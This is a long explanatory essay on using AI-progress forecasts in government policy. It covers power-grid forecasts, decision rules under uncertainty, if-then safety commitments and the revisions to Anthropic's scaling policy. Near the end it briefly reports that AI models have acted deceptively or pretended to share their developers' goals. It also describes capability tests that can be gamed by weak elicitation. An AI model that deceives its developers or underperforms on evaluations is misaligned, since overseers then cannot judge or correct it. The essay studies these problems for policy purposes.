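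Japan's mistake could cost no more than the project's budget. Britain saved a modest sum each year, but nobody could estimate its resulting loss then, and nobody can now. This doesn't prove that governments should always fund the optimists, because spending ¥54 billion on every confident forecast of a new kind of computer would have been enormously expensive. But small, continuing support for several approaches would have limited the damage from both countries' errors.

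### Too few power stations or too many

Electricity companies face the same problem with far more money at stake. A large AI data centre takes about two years to build, but a major power line can take ten, so utilities have to start building before they know whether the data centres will need the power.

American utilities have overbuilt before. In the 1970s they expected electricity demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, as it had for decades. A public power agency in Washington State started building five nuclear plants, finished one, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. A 1999 *Forbes* article predicted that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade, but data centres used about 2% in 2010.

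Demand then stayed nearly flat for years because servers became more efficient, but it began to climb steeply in the late 2010s. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, up from 58 in 2014. It projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028. The gap is roughly the annual output of 29 large nuclear reactors running nonstop. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that data centre use worldwide would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700.

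Utilities have revised their forecasts faster than they can build. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up their predictions of five-year growth in American peak demand. The total was 23 gigawatts in 2022, 128 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. Data centres accounted for about 90 gigawatts of the 2025 figure, but market analysts' estimates implied only about 65. One reason for the difference is that developers often ask several utilities to power a project they will build in only one place. If the analysts are right, building gas plants to supply the extra 25 gigawatts would waste about $50 billion, at around $2 billion per gigawatt.

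A shortage is expensive too. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a later year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and to the permitted maximum of $329 for 2026–27. In December 2025, PJM's auction for 2027–28 ended about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target.

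PJM buys enough capacity to meet the demand it forecasts, so its spending depends on that forecast. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres, including some not yet built. Households and small businesses share that cost through their bills, whether or not the data centres open. Regulated utilities usually earn a return on what they invest, so they have little reason to question a high forecast.

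In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator decided that large new data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been genuine and moved to other states, but many applicants were evidently unwilling to commit to paying for most of the power they had forecast they would need.

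The dot-com forecasts don't prove that today's forecasts are too high. Companies are putting far more money behind their plans this time, with Epoch AI estimating nearly $1 trillion a year in capital spending on AI. But electricity customers may be paying for a gas plant for 30 or 40 years, even if a company writes off its data centre after a few.

### The harm of expecting too much or too little

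The most obvious cost of expecting too much from AI is wasted money. A government may also write regulations for the wrong kind of system. If lawmakers in 1985 had believed the Fifth Generation forecasts, they might have required inspectors to approve every rule in an AI system's knowledge base. That requirement would suit a logic program but not a language model, which has no such list of rules.

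Sarma and colleagues add that premature regulation can favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff, over start-ups. It can also restrict open models and hold back AI tools that defend against attacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Arguments for regulating to prevent catastrophe have a similar problem, since the disasters that a rule prevented are also impossible to count.

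Overconfident forecasts also damage credibility, sometimes for a whole field. Lighthill's pessimism in 1973 was partly a reaction to promises that AI researchers had made in the 1950s and 1960s and failed to keep. They had predicted useful machine translation, for example, and governments had spent enormous sums with little result. Their exaggeration helped create the scepticism that later researchers faced.

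A warning system can lose credibility even when its forecasts give the right probabilities. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who spend an hour running up the hill lose $60 worth of work, and a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep, so the boy should shout whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. At that threshold, up to 90% of his warnings could be false, but the villagers in the story stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

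The ministry with the 5% cut-off has the same problem. If it acts on 100 separate warnings, each with a 6% chance of being right, it will spend £100 million and prevent about six attacks that would have cost £120 million in total. The policy saves about £20 million, but newspapers will be able to list about 94 times the ministry spent money on a false alarm.

Roulston and Smith modeled how a forecaster should act when people ignore warnings that are often false. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so if warnings are issued at a 30% probability, 30% of people respond. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when protection costs almost nothing. Britain's weather service used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But the model assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When events are rare and the public is impatient,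 raising the threshold that far saves less than 5%, and Roulston and Smith admit that researchers know little about how people really respond. Their result supports warning the public less often than experts are warned, but it is a poor reason to withhold a 10% risk from a minister.

A forecast that underestimates AI leaves a government unprepared. Sarma and colleagues accept that labour policy can wait for evidence of job losses, but point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up. A government that starts only when unemployment rises will be too late for the people who lose their jobs first.

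A surprise can also lead to rushed law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its version. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models, including the compute threshold, in talks that ended with a three-day session in December 2023. The Commission could have anticipated such models, because GPT-3 had been available since 2020. But few forecasters expected one to become a mass-market product so quickly, and a rule written in 2021 might have fitted GPT-3 but not later models.

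### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI progress can change how fast that progress happens. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry turned this observation, known as Moore's law, into a plan by using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

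The shared forecast worked because chip companies depend on one another. A company that wants to make smaller transistors in two years needs other companies to have the right machines and design software ready by then. The forecast gave them all the same date to aim for, and anyone who expected competitors to meet it had to spend enough to keep up. The Fifth Generation project also had a shared plan, but its technology did not succeed. A forecast can speed up progress only if the progress is possible and somebody wants the result.

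Forecasts of AGI may have a similar effect. A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 attracts investment and researchers, which could make it arrive sooner. A prediction of 2060 could lead investors to put their money elsewhere.

A forecast that countries will race to develop AI can cause them to race. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer to test their AI systems carefully, but each would rather hurry than come second. If either believes that the other is hurrying, it will hurry too, and the other will then have reason to hurry even if the original belief was false. The United States followed some of this pattern when it responded to the Fifth Generation project by outspending a rival whose machines never became a threat. Vice President Vance's reaction to AI 2027 suggests that even a scenario written as a warning can strengthen the argument for racing. But a government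 that dismisses a real race could fall behind.

Other forecasts lead people to prevent what was predicted. Engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people took this as proof that the repairs had worked, others as proof that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary. But many of those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

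If a forecast determines what the government does, there may be no single probability that is right. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it acts, and the government acts on any forecast above 5%. A forecast above 5% will be too high, because the government will act and the true chance will be 2%. A forecast of 5% or less will be too low, because the government will do nothing and the true chance will be 20%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a causal forecast for each choice.

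A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a similar point about asteroids. If everyone is sure that governments would deflect an asteroid, the chance of a collision is close to zero, but a government that did nothing because of that low probability would make the collision likely. The reader thinks the problem is worse for AI, because making a system useful includes making it controllable, so it is unclear what a world without safety work would look like. That is a good reason to specify what each forecast assumes about safety. Forecasters can still compare two policies that they have described in detail, so the reader goes too far in concluding that probabilities are entirely useless.

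Self-defeating forecasts also make track records less reliable. If a forecaster gave the attack a 20% chance and this prompted the government to prevent it, that forecaster gets a slightly worse Brier score than one who said 0%. A ministry that hires forecasters by their scores could therefore favor those whose warnings don't lead to action.

### Forecasters' interests and shared beliefs

People who publish forecasts often benefit from a particular answer. The heads of AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect AGI soon. Safety organisations attract more donations when people are worried, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect. In the Lighthill affair, almost everyone had a stake in the outcome. Donald Michie, who defended Edinburgh's research, was asking for a bigger budget and better computers. The research council was worried about the cost, and Longuet-Higgins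 had been in conflict with Michie's department.

An interest can influence which evidence people see, even though it doesn't make a forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sarma and colleagues also report that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, although it differed substantially from the released model. Forecasters who extend a trend in test scores include results like these.

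Shared beliefs are harder to detect than financial interests. Many of the people who forecast AI know each other, read the same blogs and get money from the same funders. Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's and Davidson's models, has also funded Epoch AI, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead to correlated errors. They thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments on their own report, which shows that the field is small but that its factions still talk to each other. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first draft, so AI companies' products helped assess forecasts about those companies.

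Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber, in which a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment. They also criticise reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for questions that will take decades to resolve. If careful thought leads people towards the truth, the best way to predict a careful group is to think carefully. But if there is little evidence to think about, the easiest way to score well is to repeat the last published median. Forecasters in future tournaments could then agree more even if they had learned nothing new.

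Correlated errors limit how much a government can gain by asking more forecasters, just as they limit how much it can learn about one forecaster from similar questions. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. One forecaster with different sources and friends could add more than another hundred from the same circle. Sceptics share circles too, so an official who consults only economists or only critics of AI companies has the same problem.

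The argument for listening to insiders is that they have the best information. Sarma and colleagues think that the most important warning sign of very rapid progress is AI's contribution to AI research, and that AI companies are best placed to measure it. Outsiders can't see how much of a company's code AI writes, which experiments failed or what an unreleased model can do.

Insiders can misjudge even their own work. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now obsolete, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps today. It is still a good reason to ask a company for measurements as well as its employees' impressions.

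Neither insiders nor outsiders have been consistently better at forecasting AI. In 1972 an outsider who had spent two months reading about the field gave a better forecast for the year 2000 than some of its respected scientists. In 2025 the heads of AI companies forecast the next year and a half better than most of the experts on LEAP's panel. The insiders of 1972 were predicting abilities that no machine had come close to, while those of 2025 had already seen early results from models the public had not seen.

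## Making decisions that do not depend on one forecast

A government often can't tell whose probabilities to use. But sometimes one plan does reasonably well under every credible forecast, and ministers can adopt it without deciding which forecast is right.

### Three plans for two futures

Suppose a dangerous AI capability, such as reliable help with making a biological weapon, will arrive either early or late, and nobody knows which. A government can impose strict rules now, wait, or prepare. Preparing means paying for tests, drafting the rules and agreeing on a trigger, meaning an observable event or measurement that sets off a planned action. The costs below are invented, and they include the cost of each option and the harm it fails to prevent.

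| Plan | Cost if the capability comes early | Cost if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 |
| Prepare, with a trigger | 8 | 1 |

If the chance of early arrival is *p*, the expected costs are 6 for strict rules, 20*p* for waiting and 1 + 7*p* for preparing. Preparing costs less than waiting when *p* is above 1/13, or about 8%, and less than strict rules when *p* is below 5/7, or about 71%. An adviser who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 70% should therefore both recommend preparing.

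That agreement depends on the tests detecting the capability in time. If they detect it late, preparing costs 16 instead of 8 when the capability comes early, and the plan is cheapest only when *p* is between 20% and 33%. The adviser who says 10% should then recommend waiting, and the one who says 70% should recommend strict rules.

Better detection can therefore be worth more than a more precise forecast of the arrival date. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the cheapest plan costs 6 with late detection and 3.8 with timely detection. Revising the estimate from 40% to 50% saves nothing, because it doesn't change which plan is cheapest, whether detection is late or timely.

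Nobody can supply a perfect forecast, and having one would help less if tests detected the capability in time. A government that knew when the capability was coming would impose strict rules if it was coming early and wait if it was coming late, for an average cost of 2.4. That is 3.6 less than the best plan with late detection, but only 1.4 less than the best plan with timely detection.

Tests can also miss the capability entirely or raise false alarms. If a miss costs 21 (the cost of waiting plus the wasted preparation), preparing can be the cheapest plan only if the tests give timely warning more than about a quarter of the time. False alarms matter less in this example. If they occur in one in four cases where the capability arrives late, and each adds 6 to the cost, preparing is still cheapest when the chance of early arrival is between about 17% and 64%.

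### Choosing without probabilities

Some methods, such as the scenario planning used in the British scenarios for 2030, don't use probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare scenario planning to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that governments aren't adequately prepared for. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

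A very cautious government could choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. In the example that is strict rules, which never cost more than 6. It could instead use minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, and compare plans by their regret. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the future that actually happens.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
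|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Prepare, with a trigger | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The method chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is preparing. If detection is late, preparing has a maximum regret of 10, and the method chooses strict rules instead.

Minimax regret would give the same answer if early arrival had a one-in-a-million chance, so it is a poor guide when people know something about the odds. Its answer can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a fourth plan is added that costs 1 if the capability comes early and 30 if it comes late. The new plan would not be selected, but it lowers the best available cost for early arrival to 1, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 7. The largest regret of strict rules stays at 6, so the method now selects strict rules, even though the costs of both plans are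 unchanged.

In robust decision-making, a method that researchers at RAND helped to develop, analysts use a computer to test a plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then change it and test it again. In the example, they would find that preparing is never the cheapest plan once its cost in an early future exceeds about 17.7, so they would try to speed up detection. They can't use the method to find a weakness that the computer model leaves out, such as a minister who ignores the test result.

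### Which signals RAND would trust

For the real decision, Sarma and colleagues rated the evidence that officials are likely to hear about.

| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | More compute doesn't guarantee more capability |
| Investment in AI | High | Markets can be wrong |
| Movement of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the people asked are a biased sample |
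| Scaling laws (measured links between compute, data and performance) continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if training methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | No consensus, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The high rating for earlier forecasts seems too high by that standard, because forecasters share sources and funders and respond to the same new models. In 2025, some also changed their forecasts to later dates. Sarma and colleagues reply that Kokotajlo's revised date of about 2030 was still far earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before. The low rating for economic forecasts is reasonable for 2050 but may be too low for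 the next year or two, since Todd found that these forecasts had recently done better than forecasts of test scores.

An official could reasonably use the compute trend to plan electricity supply, and the shift in forecasts towards earlier AGI dates as a reason to start preparing. A forecast of a specific AGI date is too weak a basis for deciding when a programme should end.

Sarma and colleagues also list five things to monitor:

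- scores on reasoning tests that are hard to pass by memorising answers
- the share of AI research that AI automates
- productivity gains, and how deeply firms adopt AI
- the cost of the largest training runs, and whether capability still rises with it
- results from government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous capabilities

Each of these measures is relevant to a dispute between forecasters. For example, the reasoning scores are evidence about whether current methods can lead to AGI, and the research share is evidence about whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development.

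Officials would have to check these indicators often. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September models had scored 94% on it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that annual reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly. They want monitoring to work more like quantitative finance, with analysts combining many imperfect signals as they arrive.

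They suggest two triggers for rethinking longer timelines: AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither is precise enough yet. Recent models can finish tasks that take people about a week, so they may be only about four months from finishing two-week tasks at a 50% success rate. The time horizon at an 80% success rate is about five times shorter, so models would meet the same trigger eight or nine months later. A government that adopted this trigger would have to specify the success rate, the tasks and who runs the test.

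Sarma and colleagues want these indicators to trigger a review, not to set off policies automatically. They say thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what the thresholds mean, and the right response depends on circumstances. A review is less likely than an automatic policy to produce a bad rule, but it also makes it easier for officials to do nothing.

### Policies that do and don't depend on timelines

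Some policies are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a method nobody uses today. Examples from Sarma and colleagues are having technical experts in government, being able to test AI systems, tracking trends, and maintaining forums for international coordination. They also recommend funding research and training continuously, because stopping and restarting whenever forecasts change is expensive.

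Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if dangerous AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense if change will be gradual. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state what they are assuming about timelines and when they will check those assumptions. For security, they recommend planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because setting up a testing team too early does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous capability.

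The weakness of choosing policies that are useful in every future is that almost anyone can describe a favourite project that way. A stricter test is whether the government would still want the policy if AI progress stalled. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that progress will continue and don't develop a scenario in which it stalls, so the policies they call "robust" are robust across fewer futures than the word suggests. Better cyber defences would easily pass this test. A large new agency for testing frontier models might not, though a small team would cost little to keep.

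### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a trigger plan for AI developers. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance (above 10%, for instance) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person might have $50,000 and six months. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model.

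People who disagree about timelines can support the same commitment to adopt safeguards if AI reaches a specified capability. Someone who expects that capability next year also expects the safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects companies to do little more than run some tests.

Researchers should not ask novices to make a weapon with an AI's help, even though that would be the most direct test. They can instead give people similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests are sets of questions. A model that can't answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that can answer them still might not be able to guide a real project. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* suggests leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests show that the capability is near.

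Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. Transformer describes a similar blueprint for governments that matches possible developments to policy responses in advance. Its triggers could include actual harms as well as capabilities, which would suit risks such as fraud that build up through many small incidents.

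### What happened to the companies' commitments

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic's framework implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

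Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy in February and reported that the commitment had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that it had activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. But the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also produced ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this mostly hadn't happened.

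Anthropic then removed the language that implied a pause. Some of the strongest measures, including security good enough to stop other governments from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps this structure.

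Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. The commitment to pause was always conditional, since an escape clause let the company relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Williams and Freund think being honest about this is better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical, describing the change as essentially giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that Anthropic finds reasonable.

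The critics have a point, because even a conditional promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. But a threshold works only if measurements are precise enough to show when a model has crossed it. The February policy sets its AI research threshold at a model that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace was close to that threshold, but so uncertain that METR couldn't say with confidence whether the company had crossed it, despite its unusual access to the company.

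Anthropic has since delayed pretraining a model by six weeks, so a company can evidently hold back a model without a published trigger. But outsiders couldn't have predicted this delay and can't easily check whether Anthropic has met the higher standard it set itself. Amodei now wants governments to be able to enforce such limits. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

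### Resilience or early restriction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development. In later work they call their approach resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. For example, updating hospital computers would help protect patients from criminals whether or not those criminals use AI.

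Governments can build resilience without predicting when AGI might arrive. At a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School, Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, said that disasters are often unavoidable and that officials should judge themselves by the harm they prevent. In her example, 4,000 deaths are terrible but much better than 100,000.

A reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Policies that build resilience meet that standard well for cyberattacks and epidemics, where better defences save lives at any level of risk. They would help much less with a permanent loss of control over AI, because there may be no chance to recover.

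Lifland, who expects fast progress, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

Amodei also expects fast progress but opposes stopping AI development entirely, because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities enough for risk prevention to keep up. Expecting fast progress therefore doesn't by itself determine which policy someone supports.

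Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk, so they would put the cost of strict rules far above the 6 in the worked example. If that cost is above 8 in both futures and detection is timely, preparing has a lower expected cost than strict rules, whatever the probability of early arrival. Lifland doubts that thresholds can control the pace of AI at present. If he is right and warnings come too late to be useful, the choice is between strict rules and waiting, and strict rules have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of early arrival is above 30%.

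The two sides could therefore learn more from evidence about warning times and the side effects of restrictions than from another estimate of when AGI will arrive. In the meantime, a government has good reason to start with resilience, because it helps on every timeline, but this does not rule out restrictions on irreversible actions.

### How early a trigger has to fire

A trigger has to allow for the time it takes to measure a capability and respond to it. Suppose a study takes eight months and passing a law takes another twelve. If the capability doubles every four months, it will double five times in those 20 months, reaching 32 times its original level, so the government would have to set the trigger at 1/32 of the dangerous level.

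A trigger plan does not require a date for AGI, but it still depends on a forecast of how fast the capability is growing. If the government needed 20 months' warning and assumed a doubling time of seven months, it would set the trigger at about 1/7 of the dangerous level. If the real doubling time were four months, it would get only about 11 months' warning.

Preparation can let the government set a later trigger, with less risk of a false alarm. If the legislature passes the law in advance and officials can bring it into force within a month, the delay falls from 20 months to nine. At the four-month doubling time, the government can then wait until the capability reaches about a fifth of the dangerous level. By that point, officials have to guess less about whether the capability will keep growing.

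On very short timelines, today's models may already have passed the point where the trigger should have fired. A trigger plan is then no different from imposing the rules now. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. They treat this as a reason to start immediately and prioritize measures that governments can carry out quickly. That is sensible, but it doesn't help with a capability that arrives before anyone has built a test for it. A government that takes such short timelines seriously needs some safeguards that apply without a trigger, such as stronger security at AI companies.

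### Triggers that people game or ignore

A company that loses money when a trigger is met has a reason to test its models less thoroughly. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* notes that a model that seems to lack a capability may show it with different prompts, further training or better tools. A developer can therefore get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by making little effort to get the model's best performance. Tests can also overstate a model's capability if it has memorised similar tasks.

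Outside testers can reduce this problem. Amodei wants the law to require AI companies to host outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Lifland supports this, but thinks officials would still have to make disputed judgements about which models are too dangerous. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than a model's capabilities, but a cap limits companies' research whether or not danger is near.

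Even a clear trigger may not lead to action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done or nearly done everything that would have triggered these commitments, but companies did not stop. The essay concludes that they should pause now, as though they had made the commitments. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks, but that no single milestone has dramatically changed policy.

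These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody had agreed in advance to act on those events, and it is easy to choose a trigger after the event has happened. Some old milestones also meant less than people expected. A model that can pass a law exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, so it was reasonable to ignore that result.

A threshold without a planned response is easy to ignore. A government can make it harder to ignore by naming the official who must respond, setting a deadline, and approving the money and legal powers in advance. It can still leave room for judgement, as Sarma and colleagues want, by allowing a minister to decide not to act but requiring them to publish their reasons.

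### What a usable forecast should state

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence so policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. An official also needs six pieces of information about the forecast itself. The table shows how a briefing could present them for the LEAP experts' AGI forecast from spring 2026.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
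| Definition | AI that outperforms 2025's top professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost, as judged by most of the panel |
| Range | A median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 |
| Condition | These dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which has an 80% chance |
| Track record | None for AGI; the panel has underestimated recent progress on several tests |
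| Interests | Some panellists work for AI companies or for organisations that campaign on AI policy |
| Decision it could change | Whether to start a training programme that takes 20 years to pay off, but not whether to test next year's models |

The condition should also say what the forecast assumes about government policy, since a forecast that already assumes strict rules can't show whether a country needs them. But a long list of caveats won't help if nobody reads it. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* was written by a former Treasury adviser who worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. He would count a better-reasoned memo as a success even if the final advice stayed the same. A briefing for such ministers could put the six points into a few plain sentences and leave the distribution to an annex.

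Before anyone pays for a forecast, the easiest thing to check is whether it would change the decision. Officials can write down what they would do if the forecast were 10%, 40% or 70%. In the worked example with timely detection, they would prepare in all three cases, so they should spend the money on better tests instead.
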